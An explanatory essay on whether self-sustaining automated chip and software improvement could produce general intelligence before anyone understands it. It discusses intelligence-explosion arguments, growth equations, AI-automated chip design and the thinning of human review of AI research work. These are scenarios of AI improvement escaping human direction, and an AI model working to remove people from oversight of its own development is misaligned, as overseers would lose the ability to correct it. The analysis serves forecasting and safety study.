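# Could self-sustaining hardware and software improvement produce AI before general intelligence is understood?

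## The question and the terms it needs

Self-sustaining hardware and software improvement is a scenario in artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting. In it, automated tools keep improving computers and programs without human direction, and a search running on those computers finds general intelligence before anyone understands how it works. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in nearly all the fields in which people can.

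For example, a program might design computer chips that an automated factory then makes. The chips go into a data centre, where the design program runs faster and tries more layouts, so the next generation of chips is better again. Spare computing capacity runs search software that generates other programs at random, tests each on a wide range of problems, keeps the best and alters them slightly. For years the search finds nothing useful. But as the chips improve, it tests more programs in a day than it once did in a year, and eventually it finds one that learns languages, proves theorems and plans a business about as well as a person. No engineer designed that program, and engineers who read its code can't tell from it how the program does these things.

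For this to happen, four claims have to be true:

1. An improvement cycle, a loop in which better computers or programs help make the next, better generation, can run without people and without general intelligence already inside it.
2. The cycle yields enough computation for a very large search.
3. Blind search with that much computation finds general intelligence. (A search is blind when its proposals draw on no model of why earlier solutions worked.)
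4. All of this happens before people understand how general intelligence works.

Any of the four claims could fail while the others hold. Chip design could run itself for a century and still deliver too little computation, or scientists could work out the principles of intelligence before the search produces anything useful. If the claims were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the whole scenario would have a one in sixteen chance. But they aren't independent, because more computation makes a successful search more likely, and a cycle that starts late gives researchers more time to understand intelligence first.

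The cycle must contain no general intelligence. If making better computers takes general intelligence, either people supply it and the cycle is not automatic, or a machine supplies it and the AI that the search was meant to find already exists. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions a related objection to programs that get better at improving themselves. Some critics hold that such a process needs greater-than-human ability to start, which makes it a kind of "Catch 22".

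### Good's argument runs in the other order

The best-known argument about machines that improve machines, from the statistician I. J. Good, avoids this circle by assuming that the clever machine already exists. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can. That one could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

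Good wrote that designing the first such machine would require people to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He declined to guess at the principles only for later machines, which other machines would design. He therefore expected some understanding to come first, then the machine, then the improvement loop. In the scenario considered here, the loop comes first and produces the machine, and understanding comes later or never.

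Recent work mostly follows Good's order. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This acceleration depends on AI systems taking over research from people. Better systems provide a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better systems. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, while better hardware requires manufacturing and construction that take years. The loop-first scenario depends more on hardware because its search compensates for a lack of insight by running more trials. More efficient software would let each chip run more of them, but the search would still need chips.

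Sources disagree about whether a self-improvement loop must include a machine that can do research. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* argues that it must. Even an artificial general intelligence that could run a household would not be enough, because it might be unable to work in a research laboratory. Without a machine that can, the depth and speed of human thought would still set the pace, and there would be "no explosion, just growth as usual". A talk titled *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* argues that the process requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and that people and their machines already form one, since nobody could design a modern processor without computers.

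That last point is correct, and Chan and colleagues also give chips and chip-design tools as a past example of a feedback loop. But the existing cycle includes people, and the example doesn't show how much of it would continue without them. The IEET essay is about speed. The scenario does not strictly need an explosion, but it does need a cycle that can keep going without people. Such a cycle might still deliver the computation eventually if it improved at a steady rate, though whether it speeds up or fades depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

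### What "without people" and "solved" can mean

People can be absent from a process in three ways: they may do none of the work, choose none of the goals, or not understand the results. There is now plenty of evidence of the first kind of absence and much less of the other two, so it is easy to mistake evidence of the first for evidence of the others.

On labour, the AI company Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the figure above 90% by November. It divides AI research into execution, review and decision-making, and finds that people are withdrawing from review as well as execution. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity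 a week, of which people read about 50. These are the company's own figures. It also reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, so the process is still a long way from running by itself.

People have withdrawn least from setting goals. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the broad direction of research and make the consequential decisions about whether to proceed. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 illustrates the difference between labour and goals. The company gave a group of Claude agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored progress as a share of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers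 recovered about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. If everyone at Anthropic had left for good once the experiment began, the agents would presumably have finished this problem and had no other to work on.

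People can lack understanding even when they do all the work and choose every goal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand how a machine performs its task only long after the machine had finished it, so their criticism could come too late to matter.

The scenario requires improvement to continue without human labour or direction once it has started. People may write the original search and the original test, as long as nobody has to come back to rescue or redirect the process. Natural selection produced human brains without even that initial help, so people often cite it as proof that such a process is possible.

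"Solved" also has two senses. Solving general intelligence can mean building a working system or having a theory of how such systems work. Suppose that in 2030 a company trains a very large AI model by ordinary methods, the model turns out to be generally intelligent, and nobody can say why. A year later, the automated search from the opening scenario finds a generally intelligent program of its own. If solving means building, people solved general intelligence a year before the search succeeded, but if it means understanding, the search succeeded first, because people still had no theory. The fourth premise uses the second sense. Succeeding first would be somewhat less significant in this example, since the world would already have had AI for a year.

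Understanding also comes in degrees. I. J. Good thought his theory of the brain, based on assemblies of nerve cells, would partly explain the behaviour of the first ultraintelligent machine. A partial explanation may be the most that anyone has for some time.

### How a search can find what nobody designed

An optimisation process is any process that repeatedly changes something and keeps the changes that score better on some measure. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the power of such a process as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Working cars, for example, are a tiny fraction of all the possible arrangements of their parts. Carmakers produce them every day, but jumbling the parts at random would almost certainly not produce anything that travels.

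Blind search also hits such targets, as a toy example shows. Suppose a row of 100 switches has a single correct setting. Guessing whole rows at random would take about 10^30 tries on average. Another procedure starts from a random row, flips one randomly chosen switch at a time, and undoes the flip if the number of correct switches has fallen. This gets every switch right after about 450 flips on average, without any knowledge of what the switches are for. It works because the count of correct switches gives credit for a partly correct answer. If the test showed only whether the whole row was correct, the flips would be no better than guesses, and the expected number of tries would go back to around 10^30. Much of the argument over the third premise is about whether general intelligence has a similarly helpful measure of partial success.

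Guided search, by contrast, takes its proposals from a person or program that uses knowledge of the problem. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky contrasts blind natural selection with intelligent foresight. By his account, natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can put together a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Yampolskiy draws a similar distinction for programs that rewrite themselves. One approach checks every possible string of code up to some length and selects one that is provably an improvement. The other assumes that the system has enough scientific competence to engineer its own replacement. Checking every string is certain to find a better program if one exists within the length limit, but it is hopeless in practice because there are about 10^301 strings of just 1,000 bits.

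Evolutionary algorithms are a form of blind search modelled on breeding. A programmer starts with a population of, say, 1,000 random candidates, such as programs that steer a simulated six-legged robot. A scoring rule, the fitness function, rates each one, perhaps by how far the robot walks before it falls over. The algorithm discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with small random changes (mutation), often splicing parts of two candidates together (crossover). Then it scores the new population and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations. The programmer doesn't need to know how the robot should walk, but does have to write the fitness function and choose the form that candidates take, often a modular programming language in which every altered program still runs. Yampolskiy is sceptical of how far this goes by itself. Early gains come quickly and later ones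 shrink, and he thinks the process is unlikely to turn the underlying algorithm into a fundamentally more capable one.

Gradient descent is the method used to train today's AI models, which are neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall as that weight increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the slopes and repeats. Each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. For example, take a single weight that starts at w = 0, with a loss of (w − 3)². The slope there is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6.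 The slope is then −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. With further steps, w approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

Gradient descent is blind on the definition above, since nothing in the procedure represents why a set of weights works. But it uses far more information than mutation does. An evolutionary algorithm that tests a network with a billion weights gets one score, whereas gradient descent gets a billion slopes, one per weight, for about the computation of a few runs. People also choose the network's layout, its training examples and its loss. So a success for gradient descent is only weak evidence about what could be found by mutation and selection alone, which is how the scenario described at the start searches.

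Researchers measure the computation either method needs in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication. Running a simple network with a million weights once takes about two million FLOP, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. An evolutionary search over such networks with 1,000 candidates, 1,000 generations and 10,000 runs per candidate therefore uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, which a chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second could finish in 20 seconds. A chip a thousand times faster could test a thousand times as many candidates in the same time. How much that helps depends on how candidates are scored. In the switch puzzle with the all-or-nothing tester, a thousand times more computation is enough for ten more switches.

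## When an improvement cycle can sustain itself

The scenario's first premise requires an improvement cycle that keeps going after people leave. Whether a cycle can do this depends on its closure, the share of necessary steps it performs for itself, and its returns, how much each round of improvement helps the next. Returns must be high enough that progress doesn't fade away.

A cycle can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose machines design chips, make them and install them in a data centre, but a person still has to replace the vacuum pumps in the factory. Closure might be 99 steps in 100, but without that person the cycle runs only until the pumps wear out. Strictly speaking, a cycle needs 100% closure to run without people, and that includes routine steps such as repairs and paying for electricity. Another cycle might do all 100 steps without people, yet gain so little from each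 generation of chips that it needs a thousand years for an improvement that human engineers would have made in ten.

### Tools that improve tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long argument from 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky over whether machines could improve themselves very quickly. In the opening post, "Fund UberTool?", Hanson discusses tools in general. One type of tool aids another if people use it to improve the other, as a lathe helps make parts for a better drill. Sometimes the aid runs in a circle, so that the drill also helps make a better lathe. When the circles are short and the aid is strong, a set of tools can improve together unusually fast. Hanson thinks these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and he counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world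 economy.

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a promising set of tools that aid one another. It plans to keep its improvements to itself and work only on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knows is the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke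 up. Hanson thinks the team fell short because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

This is a single case, and it ended partly because the money ran out. Still, it shows how much a closed cycle would have to supply for itself. Engelbart's team got its funding from outside and would have needed other people's small insights too. Blind search might replace some of those insights, since it works by small changes. Users would be harder to replace, because builders learn from their complaints which changes are useful.

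### Using computers and running on them

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains why with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. He now earns $100,500 a year and mistakes this for compound interest, but his total earnings over the years still rise in a straight line, only slightly more steeply. If he put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his capital would grow by 4% a year, and each year's growth would make the next year's larger.

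To distinguish improvements that lead to further improvements from those that don't, Yudkowsky imagines $10,000 falling out of the sky. The windfall doesn't raise the long-run earnings of a man who buys the same small bond each year, but it does raise those of a man who invests half of whatever he finds. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form machines can run) that makes itself faster once and then stops is like a single bond. Engelbart's tools were like bonds with a low rate of interest because they sped up his engineering only a little, and the extra speed didn't lead to many more improvements.

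Yudkowsky applies the same test to Moore's law, the long-running trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every 18 months to two years. A commenter, Tim Tyler, had argued that computers already improve themselves because chip engineers use them. Writing in 2008, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the speed but learned nothing about the design. He guesses that very little would change in either case, and that the 18-month doubling time might become 17 or 19 months.

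He contrasts this with a case he admits is unrealistic, in which the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design and use equally fast robots as hands. After 18 months the chips are twice as fast, so the engineers think twice as fast and the next doubling takes nine months, then four and a half. On this simple arithmetic, all the doublings happen within three years. If the engineers suddenly received chips from six doublings ahead, progress would be 64 times faster. But these engineers are simulated people, so this very strong loop isn't the kind the scenario needs.

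Several commenters disputed the guess about Intel. One pointed out that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and that engineers must simulate a design to find its errors before making it. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines and hardly notice the cost, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. A former Intel engineer, whom the others call Jed, said that a chip's speed depends on its slowest signal paths, that finding those paths takes physically realistic simulation, and that the available computing power usually limits how good the simulation is. Linking old machines would not have made up for this, because software that runs well on many processors at once was hard to write and even harder to change.

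Jed estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He thought new manufacturing processes would probably have arrived sooner too, but he had never designed one, and much of the work is physical experiment that faster computers would not speed up, so he cautiously assumed no effect. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so under this assumption Intel could have redesigned chips of about the same complexity hundreds of times over. That would have made little business sense, although he thought Intel would also have tried more radical designs.

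The commenters were right that chip designers need fast computers, and Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't known how much they relied on physics simulations. But removing an input that people need can do great damage even when adding more of it achieves little, as with water for a crop that already has enough. So old computers could have crippled Intel while future ones helped only modestly, until manufacturing caught up. Neither side's case is direct evidence about closure, because Intel's engineers keep working in both. A test of closure would leave Intel the best computers available and remove the engineers.

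### The growth condition

Hanson complained in the same discussion that Yudkowsky had given no clear line between a tremendous effect of computers on progress and a merely fractional one. A simple growth equation supplies the line. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

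Here A is performance, such as calculations per second per dollar of hardware, dA/dt is how fast it improves, R is the amount of research, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as performance rises. If β is 0, it gets no harder, and a fixed team of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If β is 1, the same team adds a fixed amount of performance each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

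To close the loop, suppose that programs do all the research and that twice the performance gives twice the research. Then R = kA for some constant k, and putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c · k^λ · A^(λ−β). As performance rises, growth speeds up if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1, because the exponent is then positive, and slows down if r is below 1. The parameter r is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

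The equation also gives the length of each doubling. When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 of the time of the last. With β = 1 and λ = 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The gap soon becomes large:

| r (with β = 1) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years to a thousandfold gain, if the first doubling takes one year | Years to a millionfold gain |
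|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 1.0 | equally long | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 | 101 |

At r = 1.2 even an infinite number of doublings would take only 7.7 years. Nothing physical can do this, so the equation must stop applying before then. (A λ above 1 is also generous, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2 but each doubling takes 0.93 of the time of the last.)

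At r = 0.8, Cunningham and colleagues would describe the growth as "fizzling out". That fairly describes the growth rate, but performance keeps rising and reaches a millionfold gain after a century. This is compatible with the first premise. The fourth is harder to satisfy, since people would have the same century to work out how general intelligence operates.

The results also depend on a fixed number of computers. A cycle that built more machines as well as better ones would have more research input than A alone supplies, and might accelerate even with r somewhat below 1. Cunningham and colleagues include such a loop in their fuller model, in which better AI raises income, the income buys more computers, and those computers produce better AI. They note that this loop could in principle drive an acceleration by itself. At present it depends heavily on people, since AI companies fund most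 of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue.

They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean growth that speeds up while outside inputs, including human labour, stay constant. This is easy to confuse with closure, but a laboratory with a constant staff of 1,000 indispensable researchers could have a self-sustaining acceleration and would still stop if they left. A fully closed cycle with r = 0.8 would continue without such an acceleration.

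### Delays and work that only people can do

The equation so far assumes that each improvement is available at once, but new chips take time to make, however fast their designers think. Suppose r is 1.2, each generation of chips doubles performance, and the first takes two years of research and one year of manufacturing. The research time falls to 1.74 years in the second generation and 1.52 in the third, but manufacturing still takes a year. By the tenth generation, research takes about seven months and the whole generation about 19. Later generations approach one year each but never take less, so performance ends up doubling roughly once a year instead of growing without limit in a finite time.

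The designers might respond by aiming for more than one doubling per generation. Growth could then keep accelerating, but they would have to make each larger leap without intermediate machines to work on. Performance could also no longer become infinite by a fixed date. The actual length of chip production delays depends on factories and equipment.

Work that only people can do sets a different kind of limit. Suppose a generation used to take 100 weeks, and machines take over all but 10 weeks of that work. If the machines are ten times faster, their part falls from 90 weeks to nine, so the generation takes 19 weeks, which is 5.3 times faster than before. If they are 100 times faster, it takes 10.9 weeks. However fast the machines are, the people's part still takes 10 weeks, so the speed-up can never be more than tenfold.

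Cunningham and colleagues find the same kind of limit when AI improves only one of two processes that training a model requires. Total costs fall quickly at first, but eventually nearly all the remaining cost comes from the process that AI isn't improving, and further progress on the one it is improving hardly matters. They call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because the part that is easy to improve has limited room for improvement. For example, a routine that already runs at half of the maximum possible efficiency can become only twice as efficient.

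The tenfold limit would rise to a hundredfold if machines learned to do most of the remaining human work, leaving people only 1% of the total. But both figures assume that people are still there to do their share. If they leave while any of it is still necessary, the cycle stops at the first step that needs them. So even a small human share, which only limits the speed-up in forecasts about faster AI research, prevents a cycle from running by itself.

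### Whether returns fade in practice

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post wondered how much of Moore's law came from the semiconductor industry hiring more and more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known evidence on this in 2020. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it shows that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, raising the level of technology by 1% raises the speed of further discovery by well under 1%. Steady progress has therefore required ever more research effort. In the growth equation, this means β is above zero.

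The finding counts against Tyler's claim, at least in its strong form. Chip engineers had better computers every year, and the record that Bloom and colleagues studied presumably reflects that help. Even so, better computers were not enough to keep Moore's law going, because the growth rate would have fallen if the research effort had stayed the same size.

However, a growing need for researchers doesn't show that r is below 1. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of research effort. If chips doubled in performance every two years while research effort doubled every eight, r would be 4, and a closed cycle with the same returns would accelerate strongly. If research effort had to double every year to achieve the same improvement in chips, r would be 0.5. Progress gets harder in both cases, and whether machines could sustain it depends on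 whether they could supply the extra research as fast as the need for it grows.

The computer scientist Ed Felten takes a more pessimistic view in a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. He looked at the Elo ratings of chess programs. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. From the 1980s onwards, the programs' computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms both grew exponentially, but their ratings rose in almost a straight line. Felten suggests that designing machines may be similar, with each doubling of a machine's intelligence adding only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer. The speed of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Over a time T, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line.

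If this is right, even a perfectly closed cycle would improve too slowly to be of much use to the scenario. With linear growth, a cycle that takes two years to achieve its first doubling takes about 2,000 years to achieve a thousandfold gain. Felten's extra logarithm shortens this only to several centuries.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so when a rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of the loop doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a new scale makes capability appear to respond half as strongly to better algorithms, it also makes research appear to respond twice as strongly to capability, and the product of the two stays the same. So the slope of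 a chess chart can't show how much a faster computer speeds up the design of the next one.

Felten's hypothesis about design could still be true. He calls it very plausible, based on what he knows about how problems get harder to solve as they grow, but says nobody can know for sure. Jed's experience at Intel suggests otherwise for chip design, because he thought its speed rose almost in proportion to computing power. He had no firm view about manufacturing processes, where more computing power would not speed up much of the experimental work. One engineer's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that r may differ between the steps of a single cycle.

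### Gain, hardness and delay together

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) combines these effects in one model. The gain, a, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research. Only a fraction of that gain, χ, survives testing, integration and deployment to reach the next system. The hardness, σ, is how quickly progress becomes more difficult. Whether improvement sustains itself depends on the ratio χa/σ, which works much like the reproduction number of a disease. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if the ratio is above 1, and its effects die away if the ratio is below 1.

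When hardness is constant, this matches the growth equation above, with λ as the gain and β as the hardness. Burtsev's ratio is then χ times r. A cycle with r = 1.2 that passes on 80% of each gain has a ratio of 0.96, which is just too low for it to amplify itself. It would need to pass on just over 83%.

Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but a high χ doesn't mean that the process runs without people. χ can be high in a laboratory full of human reviewers if they check and adopt the machines' work efficiently, and low in a fully automatic process if most of its output fails the tests. A cycle with a ratio above 1 could therefore still depend on people to keep going.

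The delay limits how quickly a lead over the expected path can grow. When the ratio is above 1, a small lead, measured on a logarithmic scale, can multiply by at most that ratio once per delay. With a ratio of 1.2 and a delay of two years, the lead grows by at most 20% every two years, however much research effort goes in. Only a shorter delay or a higher ratio would raise that limit.

Amplification can also end. In Burtsev's main scenarios, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the most that current methods allow, so the ratio eventually drops below 1. He sets the model up so that general intelligence takes 24 years without feedback. With moderately strong feedback, the ratio rises above 1 for a while and falls back well before general intelligence arrives, but the wait still shortens to about 13 years. Even feedback too weak to bring the ratio to 1 shortens it by nearly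 three years. Burtsev chose these settings for illustration, and nobody has measured the gain, the hardness or χ, so the dates have no value as forecasts. The more useful result is that a self-amplifying cycle can stall until somebody finds a new method that raises the limit. In a cycle without people, the search would have to find that method too.

Burtsev also warns that fast progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. More money, computers and researchers can all produce rapid growth while the ratio stays below 1. For example, decades of exponential growth under Moore's law don't show how much computers contributed to that growth.

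Improvements can also spread between organisations. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 by itself, so that its improvements die out, but each also passes on enough to the other to add 0.4. Together they have a ratio of 1.1, so their improvements build on each other. Tyler made a similar point about Intel in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Intel's chips may do little for Intel directly, he wrote, but they help people around the world who write software and design components that Intel then uses. This feedback strengthens the returns but makes closure much harder to reach, because a cycle that relied on it could run without people only if machines replaced the outside programmers, suppliers and customers as well as Intel's engineers.

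## How much of chip design runs without people

A hardware cycle with no people in it would have to design, make and install its chips. Design should be the easiest of these steps to automate, because its inputs and outputs are all computer files.

To design a new chip for running AI models, engineers first write a specification of which programs it has to run well, how much power it may use and what it may cost. They then choose an architecture: how many processing units the chip has, how much memory each one gets, and how data moves between them. Next they describe the circuits in code, at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). They also test whether this code does what the specification requires, which is called verification. Software converts the RTL into logic gates (synthesis) and then arranges the gates and wires on the surface of the chip. Finally, the company releases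 the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. A mistake found after tape-out usually delays the chip by months.

Software has handled synthesis and wiring for decades, because nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. More recently, AI models have begun to propose architectures, write RTL code and operate the verification tools. People still write the specification and decide whether a design is ready to send for manufacture.

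### Specification and architecture

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, claims to have automated nearly all of the architecture stage. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, the company says its AI agents invented a general-purpose processor called Frostbite and a new instruction set, the list of basic commands that programs can give the processor.

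While a program runs, an ordinary processor works out which instructions depend on which others, and this takes circuitry and power. Frostbite's compiler instead turns each program into an interaction net, a graph in which connected nodes rewrite each other in pairs. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can process them in any order, or all at once, and get the same answer. For example, searching for ways to place five queens on a 5×5 chessboard so that none attacks another takes 3,183 small operations as an interaction net. The longest chain that has to run in order has 262, so on average about 12 operations can run at the same time.

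The company's staff chose the programs that the chip had to run well and, according to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the scoring criteria. The agents then read research papers, built simple models and picked one concept. Their first description of the chip was 141 pages long and was later deleted because many of its numbers were physically impossible. After that, they wrote the specification in a formal language that a proof-checking program could read. Swarms of agents proposed changes and tested each one, first in a fast software model of the chip and then in the circuit design. They tried 58 ideas and kept 37.

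Across 25 test programs, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a comparison core. The figure was 6.02 on the ten programs that the agents had used to tune the design and 3.83 on the other 15, where individual results ranged from 1.15 to 23.12. These figures are the company's claims about a simulated chip that nobody has manufactured. The comparison core is a fairly simple type that runs instructions in the order they arrive. The company says it can't name the core for legal reasons, and it has not yet tested Frostbite against the more elaborate processors found in laptops and servers.

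Architect Labs says its agents started with "zero architectural priors", but they had read the literature, and interaction nets date from 1990. The company also reports a behaviour that no human specified, in which an idle part of the chip takes spare work from its neighbour. Programmers of parallel computers have used that technique for decades. So the agents seem to have combined known ideas in a new way, as human architects usually do.

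Some researchers expect machines to get much better at chip design than people. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, argues that human teams consider too few of the possible designs. A simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each already has about 10^36 versions, while a well-funded company seriously explores perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation. Sankaralingam, who works at the chip company NVIDIA, proposes an "idea factory" that would take in 10,000 candidates a week. Language models would assess whether each candidate could work at all and keep 2,000. Several specialised models would then criticise those and cut them to 500, and simple performance equations would reduce them to 100. Twenty would get a purpose-built simulator, five would be tested in standard simulation software, and one or two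 would move towards manufacture.

To test the idea, Sankaralingam took 95 recent papers that each proposed a new mechanism for a processor. A language model read the first three pages of each paper and wrote down the problem. A second model, which was given only the problem, proposed five solutions, and a third compared them with the published one. It rated 471 of the 475 proposals workable, and 232 of them matched the published mechanism. Each took 10 to 20 minutes.

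This result is impressive if the judging is sound, but the judge was a language model. The first pages of a paper also usually describe its solution, which could leak into the problem statements, although Sankaralingam says that people checked every statement for leaks. The figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives the success rate as 95%, but 471 out of 475 is 99%, and elsewhere it describes 165 runs with 32% exact matches. None of the experiments produce the designs promised in the introduction, which would be two to three times better than human ones. In a later blog post, Sankaralingam calls the direction a hypothesis that other researchers should stress-test.

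If the result holds up, solutions are now easy to produce and well-stated problems are scarce, as Sankaralingam concludes. In the experiment, human researchers had found all the problems and judged them worth a paper. The idea factory would instead extract problems from performance data that chips in use send back, and a machine could do at least some of that.

For *Redwood* (2026), another Architect Labs project, two human architects still wrote the high-level specification of an AI chip for robots and drones. The company says its AI system produced everything below that level, including the RTL, tests and software, in under two weeks. Redwood runs only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture.

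Specifying the chip might be easier for a self-sustaining cycle than for a chip company. A company has to guess what its customers will want in three years, while the cycle's chips would only have to run its own search program. People could write the goal once, for example to run as many trials as possible per dollar, and then leave. This would work only if the same goal stayed useful for decades.

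### Writing and improving the circuits

The best evidence that AI-written changes reach real chips comes from OpenAI, though nearly all the figures are the company's own. In a November 2026 post, the company describes how its models helped engineers design Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. The work began in early 2025 with a small model, o3-mini, and mostly involved finding smaller circuits for the same arithmetic. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The models' changes worked in the manufactured chip, and the team estimates that they reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which does many calculations in parallel, and by 10% in the matrix unit.

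OpenAI also worked with the chip company AMD. It reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area on circuit blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, compared with versions that engineers had already optimised heavily. It describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it has sent for manufacture. (Google had earlier accepted a circuit simplification for one of its AI chips from AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs.)

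If a year of progress really took five months, work on these blocks went about 2.4 times as fast as before. The gains are small for the scenario's purposes. Even if each cycle improved the whole chip by 14%, the best result for parts of a chip, doubling performance would take more than five cycles. OpenAI also doesn't explain how the 14% figure combines power, performance and area.

OpenAI compared five of its models on two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. One task was to rewrite an existing core so that it executed more instructions per second, and the other was to design the core from written requirements. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area. OpenAI scored the rest by multiplying instructions per clock cycle, measured on programs the models had not seen, by an estimate of the highest clock speed. Across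 9,881 scored runs, newer models generally did better, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when all the models had a similar budget.

All five models did better when they started from written requirements than when they improved the existing core, at least with that budget. OpenAI suggests this is because a model that starts afresh can leave out features of the original core, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that add little speed on the test programs. The result therefore may not mean that human designs hold the models back. The company says the test would be closer to real chip design if it required those features, set a tighter limit on area, and checked timing after physical synthesis.

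In these tests, people could still compare the results and choose what to do next. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) left a loop of AI agents to improve a processor core for weeks without intervention. The loop started from BOOM, an open-source core that research teams had developed for more than ten years. In each round, several agents studied different parts of the best design so far, such as a cache or the unit that fetches instructions, and each proposed a change. Other agents wrote the changes in RTL, fixed the bugs and shortened the slowest signal paths. Every few rounds, an agent merged good designs from separate lines of development.

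In less than a month, the final version of the loop made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of test programs. The core also grew by 33%, so its speed per unit of area rose by about 76%, which is the more useful figure for a search that could run on many cores at once. Part of the gain was probably catching up, since earlier versions of BOOM were comparable to low-end mobile processors, and small university teams can't add the decades of improvements found in commercial ones. AMD's heavily optimised circuits gained far less, which may mean that returns fall as a design approaches the best that anyone knows how to make.

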